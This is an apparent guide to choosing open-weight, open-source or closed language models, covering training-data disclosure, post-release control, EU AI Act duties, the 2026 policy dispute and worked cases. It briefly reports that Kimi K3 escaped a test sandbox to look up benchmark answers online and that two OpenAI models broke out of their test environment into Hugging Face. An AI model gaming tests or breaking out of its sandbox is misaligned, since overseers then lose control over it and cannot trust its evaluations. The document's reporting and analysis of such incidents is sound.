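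The legal argument for withholding training data is stronger. Anyone can search a public dataset for their own books or home address, and a match gives them proof for a lawsuit. Anthropic settled one case, Bartz v. Anthropic, for 1.5 billion dollars, so a developer facing such claims has an obvious reason to say nothing. But for a novelist whose books are in the data, that proof is the point of accountability, so it can't count simply as a drawback. Exposure of personal data is different, because publication can hurt people who have no quarrel with the developer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace makes private and copyrighted text easier to find.

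### Why developers withhold data, and what could replace it

Developers also withhold training data for reasons other than lawsuits. Some see their data as a competitive advantage, as Mistral did. Others have licensed text that they may use but not redistribute, which is why NVIDIA published most but not all of the data for its Nemotron 3 models. Restricting a model to publishable data can also make it worse, since high-quality proprietary text improves performance. *If open source is to win, it must go public* adds that copyright status is often unclear and differs between countries, so even developers willing to share their data can't always tell what they may publish.

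These reasons explain why most companies disclose little, but not why they differ so much. IBM got every point for its data while Mistral got none. This spread supports Wan and colleagues' conclusion that organisational choice is a core factor. A duty of confidentiality may prevent a company from sharing a licensed archive, but it rarely prevents the company from reporting how much its data overlaps with a benchmark.

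A detailed description can replace the data for some purposes. If it lists every dataset and version, as the Apertus list does, an auditor can often get the same texts elsewhere and search them. A description as vague as "web pages collected up to 2025" isn't enough to tell whether a given novel or test was included, and neither is a general summary such as the one the EU's AI Act requires. In the 2025 Index, at most two of the 13 companies described their data well enough for someone else to replicate it.

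Confidential access would allow more checks. Under a non-disclosure agreement, an auditor could search the real data for the test, the novels or the patterns behind a bias without making the private text public. Liu and colleagues note that their search tool works for any model whose provider has the full training data, so a company could let an auditor run searches without giving her a copy. For the first two questions, this is nearly as good as publication, provided that the auditor chooses the queries and may publish the results. For bias it is a reasonable start, but fewer people will look, and they may miss patterns that a larger group would notice.

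Such access is often less useful in practice. *If open source is to win, it must go public* describes how companies can monitor outside evaluators and withdraw their access, and how evaluators often can't confirm which version of a model they are testing. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend legal protection for third-party evaluators and more public information about how developers acquire data. The combination makes sense because an auditor who knows what data a developer claims to have used can check the files against that claim.

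Neither substitute can rule out planted behaviour, and publishing the training data cannot do so either. An auditor may inspect a dataset that was not used to train the model, which is why Zingg and colleagues warn governments against promising too much with a stamp of approval. Unless the training run was attested or otherwise verifiable, the auditor can report only that she found nothing suspicious in the files she was shown, and the employer still has to decide whether to trust the developer that supplied them.

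## Control and responsibility after release

The developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse, fix a fault for every customer at once, or shut the service down. If it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for copies that others have downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and many other companies that support open weights concede in their open letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

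According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 after it escaped a test sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, to find a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot AI could change the version on its own service and train a better successor. But everyone who downloaded K3 in July still has the model that escaped, and Moonshot doesn't know who most of them are.

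### What the user takes over

Anyone who runs a copy of the model gains much of the control that the developer gives up, and also takes on the work that came with that control. The checklist below builds on the duties that Cooley sets out for companies.

1. Test the model on the organisation's own task before anyone relies on it. Include requests that it should refuse.
2. Repeat the tests after every round of fine-tuning. *Beyond the Binary* cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards by accident, and standard evaluations often missed the damage. A bank that tunes a model on its fee schedule should therefore check again whether the model will help with fraud.
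3. Filter what goes into the model and what comes out. Hosted services often include filters, but a folder of weights doesn't.
4. Decide which outputs a person must check before anyone acts on them. The user may have no indemnity if an answer is harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory.
5. Monitor how people use the model, and name someone to read the logs.
6. Install security fixes for the program that runs the model.
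7. Look regularly for warnings and new versions from the developer, who has no list of users to notify. A new version needs fresh tests and a fresh reading of the licence.
8. Write an incident plan that names who can switch the model off, what staff will use instead, and which customers or regulators to inform.
9. Check whether the developer is subject to trade restrictions, and plan for a change in the law or the licence.

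A company that rents an open-weight model can leave the security fixes, and perhaps some of the filtering, to the host. It still has to test the model on its own task, because the host doesn't know which answers are correct for that task.

### What the developer can still do

A developer's licence conditions work best against companies that host the model openly. They do much less against hidden uses, such as the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's models that *Beyond the Binary* mentions. Even if the terms are binding, Meta would have to identify the users and find a court with jurisdiction over them to enforce those terms.

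Gating the download, so that people must identify themselves or accept terms first, lets the developer know who took the first copies, but it can't stop them from passing copies on.

In a staged release, the developer offers the model on its own servers first and publishes the weights later. Moonshot did this with K3, which appeared on 16 July with the weights due by 27 July. The delay gave outsiders time to test the model. On 23 July the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published a joint assessment of its hacking abilities (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They found that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Moonshot published the weights as planned. A staged release protects people only if someone is prepared to withhold the weights because of what testers find.

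The developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. This measure differs from the others in that its effect is present in every copy, including stolen and modified ones. Moonshot tried it with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing material related to cyberattacks so that the model would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. It also trained a version without these cuts and compared the two on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin reports the results:

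| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. The uncut version would have ranked above DeepSeek's model, which anyone could already download, but the cuts brought K3.1 Pro below it. On this test, Moonshot achieved its stated aim.

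But the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from K3, and the cuts removed only 9.5 of those points. They probably removed so little because exploiting a flaw takes much the same skill as finding and repairing one. K3.1 Pro is strong at programming, scoring within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on one test of coding agents, and Moonshot did not want to lose that ability.

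The comparison also doesn't measure how easily someone with the weights could put the missing knowledge back. An attacker could fine-tune the model on public descriptions of attacks, which would cost far less than training a model from scratch. Leaving material out of training is worth doing because it reduces a model's dangerous abilities, but it doesn't guarantee that they are gone. It may work better for subjects that overlap less with ordinary work than hacking does with programming.

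### What the EU exemption removes and leaves

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that develops it and offers it in the EU under its own name. Uploading the weights to a public repository counts, wherever the company is based. Providers of open source models are exempt from some of the duties. The European Commission (2025) explained in guidelines of July 2025 how it interprets them:

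| Duty | Open source licence | Restricted licence | Systemic risk, any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | exempt | required | required |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | exempt | required | required |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | exempt | required | required |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | required | required | required |
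| Publish a summary of the training content | required | required | required |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | not required | not required | required |

"Systemic risk" is the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic. A common estimate of training compute is

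compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The larger Apertus 1.5 model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 17 trillion tokens, which works out to 7.1 × 10²⁴ training operations, below the threshold. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, so it would reach the threshold with 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how many tokens it used, but the Apertus project used more than that for a much smaller model. K3 is therefore probably above the threshold, and if so, even a fully open licence would not exempt Moonshot.

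Under the exemption, a company that builds a product on an exempt open source model has to rely on what the developer chose to publish, while one that builds on a restricted-licence model is entitled to documentation from the developer and can complain to the EU's AI Office if the developer breaks the rules. The Commission assumes that publishing the weights, the architecture and instructions for use provides enough transparency, although the popular models examined earlier often have thin documentation.

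Exempt developers must still publish a summary of training content because, as the Commission observes, an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal anything substantial about the data. Hugging Face's *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* lists the template for these summaries among the official documents that developers can now use, although the European Commission's *General FAQ* still describes it as in development. Regulators have to request the technical documentation, but the summary is public, so anyone considering a model first offered in the EU since August 2025 can look for it. A missing summary is a reason to ask how the developer handles its other duties.

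### Why restricted licences don't qualify

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without payment. According to the Commission, a licence fails this test if, for example, it limits the model to non-commercial use, bans redistribution, requires extra licensing above a certain number of users, or requires separate commercial licences for specific uses. The Commission also regards a model as monetised if it is free up to a certain scale and costs money beyond it.

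Llama 3's 700-million-user clause is almost identical to the Commission's example about user numbers. K3 does not qualify for the exemption because larger sellers of model access need a separate agreement. The revenue thresholds in the licences for MiniMax M3 and Qwen3.8-Max disqualify those models too. The exemption depends on what a licence offers to everybody, so K3 does not qualify even though a clinic could use it for free.

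GLM-5.3 is a harder case because the Commission accepts specific safety restrictions if they are proportionate to the risk and use objective, non-discriminatory criteria. Z.ai could argue that its security review meets these conditions. However, the review applies only to the largest sellers of model access, and a company's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its customers are.

The same allowance might cover BloomZ's ban on certain uses, so a model in the G7's lowest tier may still qualify for the EU exemption. The guidelines aren't entirely consistent here either. One paragraph permits no restrictions on use except requirements for attribution and sharing under similar terms, while a later one permits the safety restrictions.

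### When fine-tuning makes a company the provider

A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of the new version. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

If the schoolbook publisher fine-tunes all the weights of the larger Apertus model on a billion tokens, roughly 10,000 books, the training takes about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations. The threshold is a third of the original compute, or 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations. To reach it, the publisher would need to train on about 5,700 times as much text, or 5.7 trillion tokens. The Commission expects few modifications to meet it at present.

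The threshold can be much lower if the developer doesn't disclose its training compute. When the modifier neither knows the original compute nor can estimate it, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. For a 27-billion-parameter model without systemic risk, that allows about 206 billion tokens of further training. If the developer had disclosed that it trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the limit would have been 5 trillion, about 24 times as high. A company planning heavy further training therefore has a reason to prefer a developer that publishes its training figures.

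A modifier that crosses the threshold must document only its own changes and the data it added, and its copyright policy and public summary need to cover only that data. The burden is much greater if the original model has systemic risk, because the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic-risk models.

The Commission notes that when someone fine-tunes a model through an interface, as gray-box customers do, control of the weights may be important in deciding who modified it. This suggests that the host or the original developer, rather than the customer, could count as the modifier, but the Commission leaves this to case-by-case assessment.

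A company can also become the provider without training anything. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its licence, as MiniMax does for its video model H3, a firm that obtains the model elsewhere and builds it into a product for the EU market becomes the provider instead of the developer. The firm would then have the provider's duties while also breaking the licence.

### Dates and enforcement up to December 2026

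The duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and can fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

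An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). It mainly concerns other parts of the Act, and Record of Record's summary of the political agreement in May lists the core duties of model providers as unchanged. The amendment matters more to some users, such as employers that rank job applications with a model. The Act classes these systems as "high-risk", and its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

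The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that ignores them takes a considerable risk.

The Act's strongest remedy works much better on hosted models. In September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI could obey such an order by switching off a service. Moonshot could take down the K3 files, and European hosts could stop offering the model, but neither step would delete the copies on private machines. This is why *Beyond the Binary* emphasises what developers do before release. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice likewise encourages developers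 of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release and on warning the companies that build on those models.

### The 2026 dispute over limits

K3's release in July 2026 made irreversibility a political issue. The model performed nearly as well as the leading American ones, and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese developers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had already considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would have effectively barred American companies from using their models without a licence.

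This dispute mixed together a proposal to restrict models because they come from China and a proposal to restrict any model that is too dangerous to publish, wherever it comes from.

Supporters of the first proposal worry mostly about dependence. In a report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models to Huawei network equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and removing it later took years and billions of dollars. The committee finds that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used in the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. It also warns that the models may behave differently in ways ordinary evaluations don't detect.

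The comparison is only partly convincing. Nobody in Beijing can switch off a downloaded model or alter it remotely. A company can still come to depend on the next version, though, and the developer can make that version more expensive, as the recent turn to restrictive licences shows. The concern about hidden behaviour is legitimate because nobody can reliably find a planted backdoor, but it applies to models from every country.

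The case for the second proposal begins with the fact that releasing a model's weights cannot be undone. This is why Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers open-weight models harder to keep safe, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The best evidence that this matters comes from the joint British and American assessment, in which K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so a real attack on a well-protected company would be harder. However, the British institute estimates that open models are only four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, according to The Decoder. Assessments can also become outdated quickly. By Moonshot's own figures, its score for exploiting software flaws more than doubled in about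 three months, even with the cuts.

Opponents of limits can cite other results from the same assessment to argue that closed models pose the greater danger. In 41 tasks on a test called ExploitBench, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, running code of the attacker's choice, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. But the institutes tested the closed American models with their safeguards switched off, and the public versions have them on. The assessment did not compare K3 as downloaded with a closed model that may refuse, which is the fair comparison for an ordinary criminal.

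The open letter makes the broadest case against restrictions. Fortune (2026) counted 25 signatories when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it, and hundreds of organisations, including OpenAI, later signed. The signatories argue that open weights increase competition, give customers control over their own data, and let defenders study the same capabilities that attackers use. They add that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders can't detect. The letter includes no measurements to support this, but in July 2026 OpenAI confirmed an example, in which two of its models had broken into Hugging Face from outside their test environment. The European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, Brando Benifei, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

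Anthropic didn't sign, but Amodei also opposes a ban. In a statement for Anthropic on 27 July, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main argument is that a ban on use by American businesses wouldn't stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He would instead restrict chip sales to China, act against large-scale distillation of American models, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

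Amodei and the signatories disagree most about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories expect software security to improve when more people can examine a model. Amodei's counterexample is biology, where someone might use a capable model to make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. Both may be right about their own examples. Programmers can fix a software flaw in days, although many organisations are slow to install the fix. This difference between software and biology is a good reason to judge models by specific abilities rather than apply one rule to all open weights.

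Companies on both sides of the dispute have money at stake. Anthropic sells closed models, and Trump administration adviser David Sacks warned that extra scrutiny of open models could let the largest companies write rules that keep out competitors. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models, and many of the other signatories earn money by hosting them.

Amodei's proposal would still lead to some limits. One argument, published in Tech Policy Press, is that mandatory reviews are ineffective unless governments can ban a model that fails. The usual reply is that a ban is unenforceable because people around the world share published weights within minutes. This is a strong objection to banning a model after its release, but a much weaker one to stopping the release, when the developer still has the only copy. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight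 Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes the related point that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

The evidence therefore supports testing the most capable models before release, with the power to delay them, more than it supports a ban by country of origin. The K3 assessment shows that outsiders can do useful tests within days. The main difficulty is that an American or European rule doesn't bind a Chinese developer that publishes at home. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons, since it has an interest in preventing them. China's position isn't settled. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that in the same July speech Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable.

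*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October Washington had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List and was relying on narrower measures, such as procurement bans. In July, Beijing was reported to be considering export restrictions that could cover open-weight models (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). A company that builds on Kimi or Qwen could therefore lose access to new versions if either government restricted them. Its existing copy would still work, but a supplier to the American government might have to stop using it. Such a company should test a second model from another country in advance.

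## Three worked choices

Someone who knows which parts a goal requires, what a release contains and what its licence allows can choose a model in five steps.

1. Rank the goals and make each one specific. "Privacy" might mean that no other company may receive the patients' notes, or only that no other company may keep them. The second version leaves many more models to choose from.
2. Mark the parts that the top goals make necessary, using the matrix of parts and goals.
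3. Take an inventory of each candidate, down to the exact version and the text of the licence.
4. Strike out every candidate that lacks a necessary part or whose licence rules out the planned use. Apply the licence to the organisation as it expects to be in two or three years, as well as to the organisation today.
5. Test the remaining candidates on the organisation's own task, with a pass mark fixed beforehand. Choose among those that pass by capability and cost.

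Weighted scoring belongs in step 5, after the strike-out, because otherwise a high benchmark result can make up for a licence that forbids the product. Writing down the reasons also helps. *HugSelect* (2026) compares choosing a model to choosing complex third-party software, and argues that the decision should be explicit and auditable.

Sometimes no candidate model meets every requirement. The organisation then has to relax one, shrink the task or do without a model, and someone with authority should decide which.

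### How this differs from a decision tree

Agrawal and colleagues offer a decision tree for the same choice. It leads to one of their four types of model (open-source, open-weight, gray-box or black-box) based on local computing resources, model size, the need for customisation, licensing requirements, and the user's willingness to take responsibility for security and privacy. Open models are the default, and a closed model is a last resort.

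That default makes sense for federated learning, where participants already own the machines they train on. A firm with no machines and no sensitive data has less reason to start there, so the five steps have no default. They also end with a named release instead of a type of model, because two open-weight models in Agrawal and colleagues' sense can have very different licences. The biggest difference is that the tree leaves out accountability. Its goals are privacy, security, autonomy and heterogeneity, none of which requires access to the training data, so it would be a poor guide for the public agency below.

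*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* gives a simpler rule in its subtitle: start small, start open, and validate. This is good advice for researchers who need to repeat their results, and step 5 includes the advice to validate. The paper recommends checking the whole process, including the prompts and the program that reads the answers, with a small benchmark built for the actual task.

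Such a test needs enough examples. If a model gets 95 per cent of 200 test notes right, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way, so a one-point lead over another model is very weak evidence that it is better.

### The capability gap in December 2026

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap in days, using the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. For each downloadable model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. The first three rows below are his results for 3 December.

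| Type of model | Strongest example | Score | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Claude Fable 5.2 | 368 | 0 |
| Custom licence | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | 93 |
| Custom licence, American | Amazon Ergo | 323 | 177 |
| Open source licence, training data withheld | no separate ranking | at most 337 | at least 93 |
| Fully open | no separate ranking | at most 337 | at least 93 |

Raschka calls both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo open-weight, but K3.1 Pro has a custom licence and Amazon lists Ergo under its own "amazon-ergo-open-weight-license". A buyer should treat both as restricted until someone has read the terms. The last two rows follow from K3.1 Pro's lead over every other downloadable model. They are only limits, so a model under MIT or Apache 2.0 may be much further behind.

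Fully open models are probably less capable than the others, as Xu and colleagues concede. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Leaderboard* gave its top openness score, 89, to several models, including OLMo 3.1 32B Think, the first Apertus 70B and K2 Think V2. It showed no intelligence score for any of them, so anyone considering one has to test its ability themselves.

The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes stronger weights. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag also varies by subject. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that on hacking and other security tasks, the best downloadable model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind.

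A lag of this size hardly matters for many buyers. A closed model had reached K3.1 Pro's score by early September, so the lag is mainly a problem for tasks that closed models only became able to do after that. Dhruv Amin, co-founder of the app-building company Anything, told Gillin that most agent work isn't hard and that using frontier models for it is overkill.

However, public benchmarks may make the gap look smaller than it is. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on those whose questions are private. Amazon (2026) reports an even sharper contrast for software engineering:

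| Test, run by Amazon | Claude Opus 5.5 | Amazon Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, a common benchmark | 71.3 | 74.2 | 77.9 |
| Amazon's own tasks, kept out of training | 85.3 | 65.4 | 58.6 |

K3.1 Pro leads Claude Opus by 6.6 points on the common benchmark but trails it by 26.7 on the private tasks. Amazon wrote those tasks and has its own model, Ergo, to promote, so Ergo's lead over K3.1 Pro on them deserves some suspicion. Amazon's interest in Ergo doesn't explain why Opus beats it by 20 points, though Amazon also sells access to Claude. The two tests may measure different skills. A buyer who looked only at the first row would have ranked the three models in the reverse of their order on Amazon's tasks.

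### A hospital group that tunes a model on patient notes

A hospital group wants a model that summarises patients' notes in its house style. It plans to fine-tune the model on 50,000 old notes, and only its staff will use it. It has promised patients that no other company will receive their records.

Privacy therefore comes first, followed by control over errors and then autonomy. The group needs the weights, the code to run them and a licence that permits its use, but not the training data.

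| Candidate | Notes stay inside? | Licence permits the use? | Hardware to run it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | no | not relevant | none | out |
| gpt-oss-120b on Tinker | no | yes | none | out |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | yes | yes, if K3's terms still apply | twelve 141 GB chips, or eight of 288 GB | out on cost |
| gpt-oss-120b, downloaded | yes | yes | one 80 GB chip | stays |
| Qwen3.8-27B | yes | yes | one 24 GB card | stays |

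The first two candidates fail because the notes would leave the building.

Kimi K3.1 Pro fails only on cost. K3's licence exempts internal use, so a hospital group that could afford the machines would lose nothing important by accepting it. The group might also gain some quality. Franzen reports that in Artificial Analysis' tests of reasoning about documents, K3.1 Pro scored 31 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 26 per cent.

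Models that fit on smaller machines are weaker. In September 2026, Mozilla compared the best models for each size of machine on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. The best model that fitted on one server scored ten points below the overall leader, and the best for a single graphics chip scored 23 below. The difference may be smaller for summarising notes, because the index is built from difficult coding and science questions, so the group should test the models on its own notes.

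The group should start with Qwen3.8-27B, because a small model costs the least to tune with an adapter and to run. Doctors can mark its summaries of 200 notes not used in tuning, counting invented facts and missed allergies separately from clumsy wording. If the model misses the pass mark, the group can try gpt-oss-120b before it considers buying a cluster.

The choice could change if the group promised patients only that no other company would keep their notes, and if its lawyers accepted a zero-retention contract. The group could then consider a hosted model, but only for prompting, because providers keep the files that customers upload for fine-tuning. If the group decided to sell its tuned model to other hospitals, it would face the same problem as the firm in the next case.

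### A firm that sells access to its own model

A software firm has revenue of $15 million a year, all from selling access to a model it has fine-tuned for insurance work. Customers send their own prompts through an API. Revenue is growing by 40 per cent a year, and the firm wants to rebuild its service on a newer base model.

Autonomy comes first because the tuned model is the firm's whole business. It needs the weights and a licence that lets it sell access, both now and after it has grown. In a year, revenue will be 15 × 1.4 = 21 million dollars. K3's licence requires a separate agreement above 20 million in any 12 consecutive months, and the firm will get there in

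t = ln(20 ÷ 15) ÷ ln(1.4) ≈ 0.86 years,

or a little over ten months. It might still be moving its last customers to the new model.

| Candidate | At $15 million | At $21 million | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, tuned through an interface | provider keeps the tuned model | same | out |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | separate licence | same | out |
| Kimi K3 | no agreement | separate agreement | out |
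| MiniMax M3 | label and notice | prior authorisation | out |
| Qwen3.8-Max | no separate licence | none until $50 million | stays for now |
| GLM-5.3 | no review | none until $10 billion | stays |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | no conditions beyond MIT's notice | same | stays |

At the same growth rate, the firm would pass Qwen3.8-Max's threshold in about three and a half years, by which time it may have stopped using the model. It would pass GLM-5.3's in 19 years.

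An acquisition could suddenly bring either date forward, because both licences count the revenue of affiliates. If a cloud company with revenue of 30 billion dollars bought the firm, the firm would need Z.ai's security review to keep using GLM-5.3 and a separate licence to keep using Qwen3.8-Max. The MIT licence on DeepSeek V4-Pro has no such clause. DeepSeek is the better choice for founders who hope to sell the company, unless GLM-5.3 does clearly better on their customers' requests.

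The firm loses some capability by giving up Kimi. On AutomationBench-AA, an independently run test of business-software tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 73.3 and GLM-5.3 scored 62.2, according to Amazon. The 11-point difference could be worth paying for, but the firm doesn't know the price. Moonshot has reportedly asked large cloud companies for up to 30 per cent of related revenue, and 30 per cent of 21 million dollars would be 6.3 million a year.

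Kimi would become an option again if the firm signed an agreement with Moonshot at a price it could afford, or if it switched to selling a finished claims-handling program, which K3's licence does not count as selling model access. Slower growth wouldn't help much, because at 30 per cent a year the firm would still cross the threshold after about 13 months instead of ten.

### An agency that must explain where its system came from

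A public agency wants a model to read applications for housing benefit and pull out the relevant facts, such as income, rent and the number of children. Staff make the decisions. The law in this example requires the agency to explain the origins of any system it uses, including its training data, and claimants' lawyers may check the explanation.

The agency's first priority is accountability, so it needs the training data, training code and proper documentation as well as the weights. It can protect claimants' privacy, its second priority, by running the model itself.

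| Candidate | Training data | Training code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not published | not published | out |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | undisclosed | a few parts | out |
| IBM Granite 3.3 | described in detail | unclear | in reserve |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | public | public | stays |
| Apertus 1.5 | public | public | stays |

The agency rules out the strongest downloadable model for a reason that did not matter to the hospital. It could find more candidates in the European Open Source AI Index, which also lists smaller models such as SmolLM3-3B, but it would have to repeat the inventory for the version it plans to use.

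The choice between Apertus and OLMo may depend on which languages the agency works in. Xu and colleagues trained the first Apertus on text in more than 1,000 languages, and version 1.5 can read about 262,000 tokens at once, enough for a thick case file. They also use the download form to send updates to organisations that run the model, which helps an agency that has to hear about faults. An agency that works only in English might prefer OLMo, because Ai2 has built a tool for searching OLMo training data and because a 32-billion-parameter model is cheaper to run than Apertus, which has 70 billion. The agency should check that the tool covers the version of OLMo it would use.

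Either model still has to be accurate enough. If it misreads one application in 25, a family could lose a month's rent, and a searchable training set wouldn't prevent that. The agency should set the pass mark using old applications whose facts staff have already established. It can also make the task easier by using the model only to extract the facts and leaving the sums to an ordinary program that staff can explain line by line. A weaker model may pass at this narrower task even if it would have failed at working out the whole benefit.

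If neither fully open model passes, the agency shouldn't quietly switch to Kimi. It can keep the work with its staff, or ask the legislature whether the duty to explain origins is worth the delay.

The choice depends on the legal duty. If the agency only had to give reasons for each decision, it could show the facts, the rule and the calculation without knowing the model's training data, so it could consider Qwen3.8-27B or gpt-oss-120b again. A model could also qualify if its developer gave the agency's auditor confidential access to the training data and the law accepted that as an explanation.

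### When a closed service is the better choice

A closed service is often right for an organisation with non-sensitive data, a short project and a task near the limit of what any model can do, such as scientific computing. On the Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 test, Amazon measured 67.9 for GPT-6 Astra, 61.2 for Claude Opus 5.5, 35.7 for K3.1 Pro and 21.3 for Ergo. Moonshot's figures, reported by Franzen, show Kimi trailing by similar margins. The gap is probably real, since both developers published results this unfavourable to their own models.

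Models also differ in how well they handle very long documents. Mozilla cites a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41 per cent. A firm searching a huge case file for every mention of a payment would notice that difference, although it could split the file and search the pieces.

Small organisations may lack the staff to run a model. In a developer survey for Mozilla, projects with open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than those with closed ones. Asked about challenges with open models, 24 per cent of developers named maintenance and updates, 23 per cent named complex deployment and hosting, and only 17 per cent named poor model performance. Mozilla campaigns for open source, so it had no reason to invent this problem. Closed services also tend to come with security certificates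 and health-privacy contracts that an organisation hosting its own model would have to arrange itself.

Price is a weaker argument for closed models than it used to be. Franzen reports that K3.1 Pro costs 2 dollars per million input tokens and 10 per million output tokens on Moonshot's own service, half the price of Opus 5.5. An organisation that has no privacy concerns and doesn't want to run servers can therefore rent a downloadable model and still be able to move it later. If it chooses a closed model, it should keep its prompts, test cases and examples in its own files, so that it loses a few weeks to testing rather than the whole project if the provider retires the model.

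### Common mistakes and the signs of them

- Relying on a label instead of the licence. The selection file says "open-weight", but nobody can point to the clause that permits the planned use.
- Treating a rented open-weight model as private. Another company sends a bill for every million tokens, which means that it also receives the prompts.
- Checking the licence against this year's revenue only. The calculation has no growth forecast and no line for a parent company, sister companies or a future buyer.
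- Demanding every part for every goal. Someone has rejected a model for its secret training data, but can't name a person who would read the data or a question it would answer.
- Accepting a description of the data as if it were the data. An auditor asks whether one particular book was in the training set, and the agency can only reply with a paragraph about "publicly available sources".
- Trusting public scores. The winner on the leaderboard drops several places on the organisation's own examples, or the organisation has no examples of its own to try. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* cites a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain equations faster than older methods. In 60 of them, the researchers had understated how well the older methods did.
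- Picking the model first and the goals afterwards. The weights in the scoring sheet changed after the test results came in.
- Budgeting for chips but not for people. The plan has a price for the server and no name next to "installs security fixes" or "reads the logs".
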